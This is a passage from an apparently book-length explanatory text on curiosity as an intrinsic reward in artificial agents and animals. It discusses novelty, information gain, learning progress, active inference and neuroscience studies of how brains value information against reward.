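Both mice are wary of the new object at first, but the hungry one starts to linger near it sooner. This makes sense if a hungry animal has more to gain from a new object and less time to be cautious.

RND agents have no such threat term. Burda and colleagues noticed that, as a result, agents that had collected all the points they could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge often kept interacting with dangerous objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that these moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, which would keep the novelty bonus high. The agent can restart the game after dying, but a mouse that sought out danger because it was rare would probably not live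 long.

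## Information gain and learning progress

An agent with a novelty bonus keeps earning reward at the 50-image screen long after it has learned the odds of every image. Two other drives reward learning itself. *Information gain* is how much an observation changes the agent's world model. *Learning progress* is the rate at which the agent's predictions or performance improve. Either drive should, in theory, get the agent away from the screen, but both are hard to calculate in practice, and people still linger at something very similar to that screen.

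### Measuring information gain

The usual measure of information gain is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's predictions after an observation and its predictions before:

information gain = Σ p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

The sum runs over everything the agent might observe. The result is in nats, like surprise, and is zero if the predictions have not changed.

De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*. Eight-month-old infants watched a shape vanish from the middle of a screen and reappear in one of four places, which can be called the corners. At first, each corner has a probability of 25%. If the shape appears at the top left, the probability of that corner might rise to 40% and the others fall to 20%. The gain is 0.4 × ln 1.6 + 0.6 × ln 0.8, or about 0.05 nats. An observer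 who simply counts appearances, starting with a count of one for each corner, would make exactly this change. Later appearances would give the following values:

| Where the shape appears | Surprise (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Top left, first time | 1.39 | 0.054 |
| Top left, second time | 0.92 | 0.020 |
| Top left, third time | 0.69 | 0.010 |
| Top right, after three times at top left | 1.95 | 0.040 |
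| Top right, after 96 appearances, 59 at top left and 13 at top right | 1.97 | 0.0003 |

The top right corner is as surprising after 96 appearances as it was after three, but the observer learns less than a hundredth as much from it.

The same arithmetic applies to the screen with 50 images. After 1,000 looks, one more raises the agent's estimated probability of one image from 2% to about 2.1% and lowers the rest slightly. The gain is roughly 0.00002 nats, even though the image is as surprising as ever. An unfamiliar junction with four possible outcomes offers about 2,500 times as much information, so an agent that seeks information will leave the screen.

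How decisively the agent leaves depends on how the gain is measured. Some algorithms measure the change in the agent's beliefs about the odds rather than in its prediction of the next image. An agent can predict 2% for every image and still be unsure whether the true figure for one of them is 1.5% or 2.5%. By this measure, another look after the first 1,000 yields about 0.02 nats and a look at the new junction about 0.3, only 13 times as much. Ten times as many looks would cut the belief-based gain by a factor of about ten and the prediction-based gain by a factor of about a hundred. The square root of the belief-based gain shrinks like 1/√N, the rate that theorists recommend for novelty bonuses.

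### Measuring learning progress

Learning progress needs no probabilities, only a record of errors:

learning progress = earlier prediction error − recent prediction error

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) compared each error with the one before it. Someone who misses a hidden character by eight centimetres and then by five has made three centimetres of progress. At the 50-image screen, the average error stops falling once the agent has learned the odds, so average progress is zero.

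*The Curious U* (2025) describes learning progress as a way to approximate an ideal learner with little computation. Engineers first proposed it for practical reasons, and researchers later showed that it is optimal under certain assumptions. Researchers have not agreed on a formula for it. They can compare two trials or two hundred, and can measure past progress or forecast the next improvement.

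Researchers also disagree about whether the sign of learning progress should matter. Suppose a character the player can usually find starts hiding somewhere else. The player's errors go up, so progress is negative, and the usual formula steers the player away from that character just when there is something new to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that this formula may be suboptimal, and propose ignoring the sign so that any change in performance attracts the learner.

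Using the absolute value of the change in score makes noise harder to handle. Suppose a learner guesses between two answers, the correct one is random each time, and the learner compares its score on seven guesses with its score on the next eight. The difference has a standard error of about 26 percentage points. Signed differences cancel out over time, but absolute differences average about 20 points however long the learner continues. Comparing scores over more guesses would reduce the noise but make the learner slower to notice real changes.

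### Approximations for large networks

Calculating information gain exactly is easy for 50 images because the agent can count them. A neural network that predicts video frames may have millions of weights, and nobody can track the probability of every possible combination. In 2016, Rein Houthooft and colleagues used a *variational* approximation, which replaces the true distribution with the closest match from a simpler family. Each weight gets its own bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. After an observation, the program adjusts the curves and adds up how far they have moved:

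gain per weight = ln(σ_old/σ_new) + [σ_new² + (μ_new − μ_old)²]/(2σ_old²) − ½

If a weight's mean moves from 0 to 0.5 and its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.8, the gain is about 0.17 nats.

This approximation wrongly treats the weights as independent. Many combinations of weights produce the same predictions, so the program can reward itself for changing its weights without changing its predictions. If the curves narrow too early, the program will also seem to have nothing left to learn in places where it still predicts badly.

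A simpler method is to train several networks on the same experience and reward the agent for going where they disagree. Suppose three networks give the chance that a lever opens a door as 10%, 50% and 90%. If one of them must be right and all are equally likely, the expected information gain from pulling the lever is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

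where entropy is the average surprise that a prediction implies. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The individual entropies average 0.45, so the agent can expect to gain about 0.25 nats. For a light that flickers at random, the networks should all eventually predict 50%, and the expected gain is zero.

Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta proposed a version of this in 2019 that uses the variance of the networks' predictions as the reward. A year later, Ramanan Sekar and colleagues combined it with a world model, so that an agent could plan a route to places where its networks would disagree. The method fails if the networks agree on the same wrong answer, which can easily happen because they have similar designs and learn from the same data. They can also take a long time to agree about complicated random images, and until they do, the agent keeps getting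 rewarded for watching them.

Estimates of learning progress depend on which errors are compared. When a robot turns from a busy street to a blank wall, its errors drop sharply even though it has learned nothing. In 2007, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Verena Hafner therefore had their program group similar situations and measure progress within each group. In 2020, Kuno Kim and colleagues instead compared the current world model with an older version of itself. The grouping method still gives wrong estimates if a group mixes learnable events with random ones. Both methods can also lead an agent to abandon a skill that improves only after long practice.

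### The epistemic term of active inference

*Active inference* is a theory, developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that describes perception and action as a single process of inference. An agent following the theory chooses actions with a low *expected free energy*, G. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025) set out the formula in *Decision, Inference, and Information*. For one action, it is

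G = −(expected value of ln p*) − (expected information gain about hidden states)

The probability distribution p* encodes the agent's preferences by giving desirable observations a high probability. The first part is called pragmatic value and the second epistemic value. A *hidden state* is a fact the agent cannot observe directly, such as whether a port has water today.

Suppose a thirsty mouse can try one of two ports. One gives water at random on half of all pokes. The other gives water either on every poke today or on none, and the mouse thinks both equally likely, so the chance of a drink is 50% at either port. If p* is 0.9 for water and 0.1 for a dry port, the expected value of ln p* is −1.20 for both. But the mouse would also learn from one poke at the second port whether it gives water today, and that information is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. G is therefore 1.20 for the random port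 and 0.51 for the other. If the mouse has no habits that favour either port, it chooses by a softmax rule, with probabilities proportional to exp(−γG). The constant γ sets how strongly choices depend on G and is not a discount factor here. With γ = 1, the mouse picks the informative port two-thirds of the time.

An agent usually receives an intrinsic reward after an observation and learns to expect it. The epistemic term is a forecast that the agent makes from its world model before acting, so the agent can head for an informative place where it has never been rewarded. The forecast's accuracy depends on the model. This difference is one of degree, because an ordinary agent with a world model can also plan for an intrinsic reward, as Sekar and colleagues' program does.

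Active inference also has no separate weight β for curiosity, because preferences and information are both measured in nats. But the choice of p* has much the same effect, since stronger preferences make the mouse less curious. With p* = 0.9 for water, the mouse would find the random port equally attractive if it gave water 82% of the time. With p* = 0.99, 65% would be enough.

The 50-image screen has no epistemic value once the agent knows how it works. The next image has an entropy of 3.9 nats, but all of that would remain even if the agent knew every hidden state, so looking doesn't reduce its uncertainty about those states. Learning how the screen works changes the agent's world model rather than its estimate of its current situation. Active inference has another term for this, which its literature calls "novelty", though it is closer to information gain as defined here. Schwartenbeck,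 Passecker and colleagues (2019) explore both kinds of information seeking in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*.

As Sweeney and colleagues note, the idea that agents minimise expected free energy is a postulate, like the assumption in economics that people maximise expected utility. Experiments are needed to find out whether people seek information in this way or seek something simpler.

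### Fifty random images and a hidden reward

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested people in an environment close to the 50-image screen. It had 61 states, each shown as a picture with three disks below it. Clicking a disk led to another picture. Three pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and the task was to reach any goal five times. The researchers showed participants the goals in advance but did not tell them how many other pictures there were or how the pictures were connected.

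Six of the states formed a path to the goals. At each step, one disk led forward and another led to one of two trap states, from which participants had to start the path again. The third disk usually did nothing, but at the fourth step it led to one of 50 other pictures at random. From any of those, one disk, always in the same position, led back to the path, and the other two led to another random picture. The researchers made the first disk each participant clicked at the fourth step lead to the random part, so everyone visited it at least once.

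A hidden restriction also meant that the path almost certainly led to one particular goal, with about a one in a hundred million chance of reaching either of the others. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 kept finding the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. After the first search, the 2-franc group had good reason to look for a more valuable goal, while the 4-franc group had no financial reason to keep looking.

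During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps but spent more time among the random pictures in its second half than in its first. In the later searches, people who had found less valuable goals searched longer and spent a larger share of their time among the random pictures. The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter from the second to the fifth. Even some of the 4-franc group kept going back to the random pictures.

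Most participants knew their way along the path. Afterwards, the researchers gave them a selection of the pictures on paper and asked them to draw the connections. At least 75% drew each link on the path correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. The selection included one of the random pictures, and 28% correctly linked it to the fourth step. Half of those had never made that move, so they must have worked out how the random part was connected.

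To find out what drove the exploration, Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four versions of the same reinforcement learning program to the choices of two-thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest. Three versions had an intrinsic reward, for novelty, surprise or information gain. The fourth had none, but could start with high value estimates for places it had not tried. The novelty version was the best model for most people, with information gain second, and it also came first within each of the three groups. It predicted more than 40% of individual choices during the first search and more than 60% during the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. It also came closest to reproducing 43 statistics of the group's behaviour.

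The measure of novelty was −ln f, where f is roughly the share of past steps that the agent has spent in a state. If someone has taken 300 steps, 30 of them at the start of the path and two at a particular random picture, the start has a novelty of 2.3 and the picture 5.0. Unlike the 1/√N bonus, this measure does not fade with experience. If an agent visited all 58 non-goal states equally often, each would keep a novelty of about 4.1 however long the agent continued. The definition therefore builds in some of the persistence the researchers observed. They expect the result to hold for any measure of how rarely a state occurs, but five searches may be too few to distinguish a drive that never fades from one that fades slowly.

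Continued exploration does not rule out information gain either. The random part contains two random disks for each of 50 pictures, plus the one at the fourth step, so an agent that learns about each disk separately has 101 to study and could remain curious for a long time. Modirshanechi and colleagues found that agents seeking surprise or information gain also roughly reproduced several of the patterns in people's behaviour. So the case for novelty depends on how closely the models fit the details of that behaviour.

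The researchers are cautious about those models. Each version with an intrinsic reward has nearly 30 adjustable parameters, and they describe it as a way to summarise thousands of choices, not as a proven account of how people think. They also point out that participants controlled the noise, bringing up a different picture with each click rather than watching it passively, and they compare this to endless scrolling on social media. All the participants were looking for a goal, and people might explore differently with nothing to find.

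### Choosing what to practise

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) asked 382 people to guess which of two foods cartoon monsters liked, and told them immediately whether they were right. The monsters came in four families. In the easiest, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined their food. In the second, they differed in two features but only one mattered, and in the third, the combination of the two mattered. In the fourth, the answers were random. After 15 compulsory guesses with each family, participants made 250 more, choosing the family each time.

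About half the participants were told to learn as much as they could about all four families for a test at the end. The rest could do as they liked.

| Share of free guesses | One feature | One of two features | Combination | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to learn | 21% | 19% | 23% | 37% |
| Free to choose | 33% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

People told to learn spent more time on the random family than on any other. They may have thought they most needed to study the family they were getting wrong most often. Still, 88 of the 196 people in this group mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 who were free to choose.

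Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices with a softmax rule. A family's value depended on the person's recent score with it and on learning progress, meaning the change in score within the last 15 guesses. In both groups, this model fitted more than 70% of people better than models that used only the score or only learning progress.

To see what following progress added, the researchers compared people whose choices depended mostly on progress with people who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong. Both groups preferred hard families, but those who followed progress spent less time on the random family. About 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the others. This fits the theory that monitoring progress keeps a learner from wasting time on what can't be learned.

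But the experiment does not show that people in general seek progress. The average weight on progress was only 0.08 among people who could do as they liked and 0.06 among those told to learn, with standard deviations of about 0.64, so many people must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave a family while they were improving. Some may have moved on once they felt they had grasped the rule. The result is better evidence that people track their progress than that they find it rewarding.

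Poli and colleagues (2022) gave 55 adults less guidance. Three characters hid behind a long hedge, and players clicked where they expected each one to reappear. The characters differed in how precisely they kept to a hiding place and how often they moved to a new one. Players could switch characters whenever they wanted and earned nothing for good guesses. They were more likely to switch when their learning progress was low, while the effect of novelty on this decision was not statistically clear. Overall, both progress and novelty influenced their exploration.

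An earlier experiment that Poli and colleagues describe found no effect of progress. Adults chose among 64 games of varying difficulty and reported how much they had improved. Their reports did not predict which games they chose next. They preferred new games and moved from easier to harder ones. People may be poor judges of their own improvement, in which case a measure based on their errors would detect progress that their reports missed. But novelty may also have been a more useful guide with 64 games than with three characters.

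### Infants and four-year-olds

In de Boer and colleagues' study, infants looked longer at the shape when its position gave them more information. Surprise made no clear difference once the analysis controlled for information gain and predictability. In 2020, Poli and colleagues had studied many of the same infants and also found that they tended to look away when there was little more to learn. However, every sequence in the task was learnable, because the shape appeared in its usual place at least 60% of the time. The experiment therefore does not show what infants would do with pure noise.

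De Boer and colleagues also gave 60 of the children an intelligence test about three years later. The infants whose looking had depended most on information gain tended to score higher, and a flexible curve accounted for 22% of the variation in scores. The straight-line analysis planned in advance found no relationship, so this result needs repeating.

The evidence from older children is weaker. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 87 children who played the hide-and-seek game on a touchscreen. When the children switched characters, they tended to choose the one that was newer to them or from which they could expect to make more learning progress. The evidence was strong for novelty but only modest for expected progress (p = 0.04). The size of the expected error had no clear effect.

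Children who were learning well also tended to stay with a character while they were improving. Those who were learning poorly did not, and the statistics suggest that they were more likely to leave as their progress increased. As a group, the children did not improve at the game, so many of the trial-to-trial changes that the model counted as progress may have been luck.

Young children may also explore new things without wanting to learn about them. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom-Up Manner* (2025) separated how new something looked from how uncertain children were about it, and found that a new appearance alone increased exploration. The researchers suggest that novelty captures children's attention automatically, in which case some of what looks like curiosity in a four-year-old is difficulty ignoring new things.

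### Whether the tasks explain the disagreement

The results of the 61-state experiment support novelty over information gain, and Modirshanechi and colleagues expect the same result for other signals that fade with learning, including measures of progress from machine learning. However, the monster and hide-and-seek experiments found evidence that learning progress plays a role. Much of the conflict is probably due to participants having different goals in these experiments.

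Someone looking for a hidden goal has good reason to seek novelty, because a goal they have not yet reached must be somewhere they have not yet been. The 2-franc group knew that better goals existed but not that they were practically unreachable. The random part, with its 50 pictures, was a sensible place to look for them, but learning exactly how likely each picture was would not have helped. In the monster experiment, participants had no hidden goal to find and might face a test, so it was more useful to work out which family they would get better at with more practice.

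Progress was also much easier to track in the monster task, where people made an explicit guess each time and immediately found out whether it was right. In the 61-state world, nobody asked participants to predict the next picture or scored their predictions. They could have noticed that they were learning only by monitoring it themselves.

Neither Ten and colleagues nor Modirshanechi and colleagues directly compared novelty with learning progress. Ten and colleagues' main analysis did not include novelty. When they added familiarity, scores and progress still mattered, but they left it out of the main model because familiarity in their task was just a record of past choices, so using it to explain choices would be circular. Modirshanechi and colleagues measured information gain one step at a time and did not test a change in performance over many trials.

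These differences cannot explain everything. The 4-franc group had already found the best goal, yet some still went back to the random pictures. Novelty also influenced children in the hide-and-seek game, which had no hidden prize. And people told to learn about monsters spent over a third of their guesses on the random family, so people can be drawn to noise even in a task that suits learning progress. A better test would use the 61-state world without any goals and ask people to predict the next picture. If they lost interest in the random part, the search for a reward would have been the main reason people stayed there when the world had goals.

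### Learning what to be curious about

In all these accounts, the agent's knowledge changes but its idea of what is interesting stays fixed. In a study described in the Zuckerman Institute's *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less* (2026), Yaniv Abir and Daphna Shohamy tested whether experience also changes what people want to know. Online, 5,831 volunteers read trivia questions and questions about practical tips, such as which snack makes good kindling. They could wait for each answer or skip it, and they rated how satisfying the answers were. The researchers measured curiosity by how long volunteers were willing to wait.

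*Learning Reinforces Curiosity* analyses people's decisions to compare two predictions about how a good answer affects curiosity. Under the theory of optimal arousal, which goes back to Berlyne's idea that moderate stimulation is the most pleasing, a good answer should satisfy curiosity and so reduce it. It should increase curiosity if curiosity is learned through reinforcement. Participants were more curious after satisfying answers than after disappointing ones, but only about related questions.

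An ordinary reward prediction error could produce this pattern. If an answer about animals is better than expected, the person will value such answers more and wait a little longer for the next one, but will value answers about medieval history the same as before. Shohamy thinks this helps explain why people who follow links online tend to move between neighbouring topics, although the study did not look at browsing.

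Existing interests complicate the interpretation. Someone who already loves animals will probably enjoy an answer about them and want another, even if the first answer did not teach them to be curious about animals. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the analysis separates a lasting interest from a change in curiosity after a particular answer.

The finding is compatible with information gain as a reward. An agent that enjoys learning could find out which subjects it tends to learn from, just as the mouse learns which corridors lead to water. Its interest in a subject should fade once there is little left to learn, but that may take a long time with a subject as large as animals. However, people may also find an answer satisfying because it is funny, useful or good to repeat to others, and they could learn to seek more answers like it whether or not these improve their world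 model.

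## Whether brains value information on the same scale as reward

Most curious algorithms add an intrinsic reward, weighted by β, to the task's reward and learn from the total. The agent therefore values a drop of water and a piece of knowledge on the same scale, and β sets the rate at which it trades one for the other. An animal's brain may instead keep separate estimates of the water and the information it expects from an action, or a circuit with little connection to reward could control the animal's curiosity.

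### Choosing to know

Information is often worth having because it leads to more reward. To test whether animals also value it for its own sake, researchers use an *observing task*, in which an animal can learn early whether a reward is coming but can't change the outcome.

Suppose two ports each give a mouse water on a quarter of its visits, after a ten-second wait. At one port, an odour at the start of the wait reveals whether water is coming. At the other, the odours are unrelated to whether water comes. If the water is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the informative odour raises the mouse's expectation to 1 on a quarter of visits and lowers it to 0 on the rest. The average is still 0.25, so a temporal-difference learner rewarded only with water would value the two ports equally. If a mouse keeps choosing the informative port even when that port gives less water, it must value something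 there besides the water.

That something could be information gain. The informative port's odour provides 0.56 nats about the outcome, and the other port provides the same information ten seconds later, when the water comes or doesn't. With a discount of 0.9 per second, 0.56 nats in ten seconds is worth 0.20 now, while 0.56 nats in one second is worth 0.51. An agent with this reward should therefore prefer the informative port less strongly when the wait is short.

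Other explanations predict the same thing. Uncertainty may be unpleasant, so the animal gives something up for relief, and early news brings more relief when the wait is long. Or the animal may enjoy looking forward to a reward, and early news gives it more time to do so. *The value of what's to come* (2020) supports this second idea with brain imaging in people. During the wait, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, tracked the pleasure of anticipation as estimated by a model, separately from the expected reward.

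A third possibility is that animals overvalue good news. If the mouse treats the good odour as worth 1.5 instead of 1, and the bad odour as worth 0, the informative port is worth 0.375 on average, compared with 0.25 for the other port. The mouse would then prefer the informative port even if it placed no value on knowing.

*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence against the idea that people and monkeys seek information because they overvalue good outcomes. In the study, 565 people chose between gambles for small sums of money, and four monkeys chose between gambles for juice. Some gambles came with early news of the result. On average, people gave up about one cent for the news, or 17% of the average expected reward, and one monkey gave up a similar share of its juice. If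 overvaluing good outcomes explained this, a taste for information should go with a taste for risk. But the people mostly avoided risk and the monkeys mostly sought it, and both still tended to give up more for information when the outcome was more uncertain.

The standard deviation of the reward predicted both species' choices better than its entropy did. A gamble with two equally likely outcomes has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while one with a 25% chance of a large reward, a 25% chance of a small one and a 50% chance of one in between has 1.04 nats. Both species valued information more for the first gamble, where the reward was more likely to be far from its average. An algorithm that adds β times the information gain to the reward would value information more for the second.

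People were also willing to pay 0.72 cents for news of an outcome that was already certain, compared with 1.06 cents for an uncertain one. They may have wanted confirmation that the money would arrive. Willingness to pay therefore does not always measure the value of information.

### Dopamine neurons that respond to both

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) gave two macaques a choice between two coloured targets. The monkeys had an equal chance of a large or a small drink a few seconds later, whichever target they chose. One colour led to a symbol that revealed the size of the drink, and the other led to a meaningless symbol. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always did.

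The monkeys might have preferred the early warning because it helped them get their mouths ready for the water. So in a second version, the researchers revealed the size of the drink 1.5 seconds before it arrived on every trial, whatever the monkey had chosen. Both monkeys still preferred to find out straight away. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices to match.

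The researchers then recorded from 47 neurons that they identified as probably dopaminergic. Consistent with the prediction-error account, these neurons fired more at a symbol for a large drink and less at a symbol for a small one. They also responded to the coloured targets, before the monkey knew anything about the size of the drink. When only one target was available, they tended to fire more if it was the informative colour and less if it was the other. The expected amount of water was the same for both colours, so a prediction error based on water alone should have been the same too. The difference in firing was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was larger in sessions when the preference was stronger.

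We would expect this if the brain adds information to reward before calculating the error. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggested that brain areas trained by dopamine would come to represent both in a "common currency". They also suggested that the brain might value information because temporal-difference learning works well when cues predict reward, so a learner of this kind should seek places with many such cues. The usual models depend on these cues but assign no value to getting them, and one popular version even avoids early information.

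The researchers analysed only neurons that distinguished large from small drinks, so a dopamine neuron that responded to information alone would not have been in the sample. The results show that the same neurons often respond to both information and reward, but they do not rule out a separate signal for information.

### Separate signals in the orbitofrontal cortex

In a 2015 study, Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin recorded neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, an area many researchers had linked to the value of options. The monkeys chose between gambles that differed in how much water was at stake and whether they would learn the result early. According to a University of Rochester news report, they accepted up to 25% less water to find out early. Their choices therefore took both water and information into account, but most of the neurons did not combine the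 two. How a neuron responded to more water did not predict how it would respond to information.

Bussell, Badman and colleagues found something similar in mice. They reported it in *Representations of the intrinsic value of information in mouse orbitofrontal cortex*, a 2023 preprint that *Nature Neuroscience* published in July 2026. Their task was the two-port example above, with a 25% chance of water and a ten-second wait. A mouse first poked its nose into a central port, where it smelled one of three odours. One meant it had to go to the informative side, another meant it had to go to the other side, and the third meant it could choose. The mice took five to eight weeks to learn the task.

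Given the choice, the mice went to the informative port 78% of the time, and most switched sides when the researchers moved the information to the other port. They waited for the odour before licking at the informative port but started licking at once at the other. Thau (2026) reports in *Wouldn't you like to know?* that they kept preferring the informative port until it gave 4 to 6 microlitres less water than the other.

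Mice usually left the informative port after bad news, so they may have preferred it because they were free to leave. To test this, Bussell and colleagues ran another version with a signal two seconds before the outcome on every trial, so that mice could leave either port during the wait and return in time for the water. Eight mice still chose information 81% of the time.

Shortening the wait made the mice less keen on information. The Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* treats this as some evidence that animals dislike uncertainty, but it fits enjoyment of anticipation and discounted information gain equally well. Bussell and colleagues point out that people and animals also seek information about unpleasant future events and about events that are already over, which enjoyment of anticipation does not easily explain. Relief from uncertainty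 is harder to rule out, because an animal that likes knowing and one that dislikes not knowing may make the same choices.

The researchers also recorded from 1,138 orbitofrontal neurons in seven mice. In the preprint, 19% of the neurons distinguished odours that promised information from odours that did not, and 21% distinguished odours that predicted water from odours that ruled it out. The overlap between the two groups was 23%, about what would be expected by chance if the two responses were independent. The overlap should have been far larger if the neurons carried a shared value signal, and smaller if separate sets of neurons were dedicated to information and water.

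A second experiment tested the common scale more directly. Four odours at the central port predicted information, no information, a large drink or a small drink. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect from the neurons' activity whether information was coming, and it was right 69% of the time. Another classifier distinguished the large drink from the small one with 65% accuracy. If the neurons represented only overall value, each classifier should have worked on the other's trials, because information and a large drink would both have registered as higher value. But the information classifier was right on only 42% of water trials and the water classifier on 50% of information trials, no better than guessing.

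So the orbitofrontal cortex does not seem to put water and information on a single scale, at least in these tasks. The area may keep any two features of an option separate, for reasons unrelated to curiosity. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, found that neurons in this area of the monkey brain encoded whichever feature of an option the monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other features.

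### Where the two values could meet

Bussell and colleagues found that mice will give up water for information, which requires weighing one against the other. In an earlier draft, *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, they argued that the brain must combine the signals for water and information to produce this behaviour.

The best candidate for a brain area that values information and reward on the same scale is the lateral habenula, which helps control dopamine neurons. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues recorded from 375 neurons there and from 294 in the pallidum, which sends signals to it. They also used each monkey's choices to estimate the overall value it placed on each offer. In the pallidum, some neurons responded to information but not juice, some responded to juice but not information, and many combined a few features of the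 offer. In the habenula, overall value alone often explained a neuron's responses about as well as a model with a separate term for each feature.

Habenula neurons fire less for better offers, so extra firing should make an offer seem worse. The researchers applied a weak electric current to the habenula while two monkeys looked at the second of two offers. The monkeys then chose that offer less often, as if it contained 0.164 millilitres less juice for one monkey and 0.036 less for the other. The current may also have affected nerve fibres passing through the habenula, but together with the recordings, the result is good evidence that the combined signal influences choices.

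The brain may compute the value of information and the value of reward separately and add them later. Dopamine neurons, which the habenula influences, could then receive a signal that already includes both. This would explain why the dopamine neurons in the 2009 study appeared to use a common scale and the orbitofrontal neurons did not.

Imaging studies in people can look contradictory. *Common neural code for reward and information value* (2019) found that the subjective value of information shares a neural code with more basic rewards. But Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and Alexander (2022), in *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information in the human brain*, found separate signals in 20 people choosing between decks of cards. In a standard analysis, two areas at the front of the brain each seemed to respond to both reward and information. After the researchers removed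 what the two measures had in common, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded only to reward and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex only to information. Their simulations showed that two fully independent systems would produce the same false overlap in the standard analysis. Twenty people are too few to rule out a weak response to information in the first area or to reward in the second, and even if the two signals are separate there, another area could still add them together.

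The other reading is that reward and curiosity control behaviour separately throughout. The strongest support comes from *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, in which monkeys' search for new objects did not depend on the lateral habenula. However, seeking novelty is different from seeking early information about a drink, and the new objects earned the monkeys no extra reward, so there was little reward value to add to the value of novelty.

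In *Temporal–orbitofrontal pathway regulates choices across physical reward and visual novelty* (2025), animals chose between offers that differed in how much juice and novelty they could expect. The prospect of something new strengthened their preference for juice, and disrupting the connection from the temporal cortex to the orbitofrontal cortex altered this effect. This suggests that the brain does not value juice and novelty completely separately. But the two values don't seem to be simply added together either, because a fixed bonus for novelty would make an offer more attractive without changing how much the juice counted.

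For information about rewards, current evidence favors the view that the brain adds the value of information to the value of reward at a late stage. Temporarily silencing the lateral habenula would be a stronger test than stimulating it. Researchers could have monkeys choose between offers with the same juice, only one of them informative, and between equally informative offers with different amounts of juice. If a single sum drives both kinds of choice, silencing should weaken both preferences together. If information has its own route to action, the monkeys should still prefer the informative offer but choose the larger amount of juice less reliably.

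### One stored total or two

Even if the brain adds the two values, it could do so before or after learning. The usual curious program does it before. If i is the information received, and each choice ends with its outcome, the program stores one value per option:

Q ← Q + α[(r + βi) − Q]

The alternative is to learn two values and add them only when choosing:

Q_water ← Q_water + α₁(r − Q_water)

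Q_info ← Q_info + α₂(i − Q_info)

choose by Q_water + β·Q_info

The random network distillation agents that played Montezuma's Revenge used one set of values for points and another for novelty. The model that best fitted the mice's choices in Bussell and colleagues' experiment also had separate prediction errors for water and information.

That fit is weaker evidence than it sounds. If Q_water and Q_info both start at zero and share a learning rate, and β never changes, then Q_water + β·Q_info always equals the single Q stored by the other agent, so the two agents make identical choices. A model with two values can fit better only because it allows for differences such as separate learning rates or, as in the mouse model, a discount that applies only to information.

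If the brain stores separate values for water and information, it also needs a separate teaching signal for each. If dopamine neurons instead broadcast a single error for both combined, an unexpectedly large drink would raise the value of information as well. Bussell and colleagues suggest that dopamine may strengthen one group of neurons only in the context of information and another only in the context of water. The brain would then need some way to switch between the two, and nobody has identified the structures that recognise a cue as informative.

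The two kinds of agent behave differently when the relative worth of information changes suddenly. Suppose the informative port gives an average of 3 units of water and 1 unit of information, and the other port gives 5 units of water. With β = 3, the totals are 6 and 5, so both agents choose the informative port. If the mouse then becomes much thirstier, halving β, the totals should be 4.5 and 5. An agent that stores the values of water and information separately recalculates and switches immediately. An agent that stores only their total still has 6 and 5, and with a learning rate of 0.5 it would have to visit the informative port twice more before that port's stored total fell below 5.

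Researchers could run this test by training mice while they are mildly thirsty and looking at their first choices on a day when they are very thirsty. An immediate switch would rule out a single stored total. It would not prove that mice store two values, because a mouse with a good world model could remember what each port provides and work out a new total. To tell these apart, researchers could briefly boost dopamine each time an informative odour arrives, then let the mouse choose between that port and another when neither provides information. The mouse should favour the port at first if the boost had raised a single total, but should show no new preference for it if the boost had trained only a value for information.

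## Control, skills and self-chosen goals

Novelty, surprise, information gain and learning progress all concern what an agent knows. But an agent can predict its surroundings perfectly and still have no influence over them. If control came before prediction, as Barto thinks, animals should care about the difference. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of influence called *empowerment*.

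### Influence in bits

Empowerment is how much influence the agent's available actions have over what it will observe next. The measure comes from communication theory, where the *capacity* of a channel, such as a telephone line, is the most information it can carry. Here the channel runs from the agent's action, A, to its next observation, S′:

empowerment = max [H(S′) − H(S′|A)]

H(S′) is the entropy of the next observation, and H(S′|A) is the entropy that remains once the action is known. "Max" means the highest value across all ways of choosing between the actions. Empowerment therefore depends on what the agent could do in a situation, not on what it actually does. The usual unit is the bit, which is about 0.69 nats.

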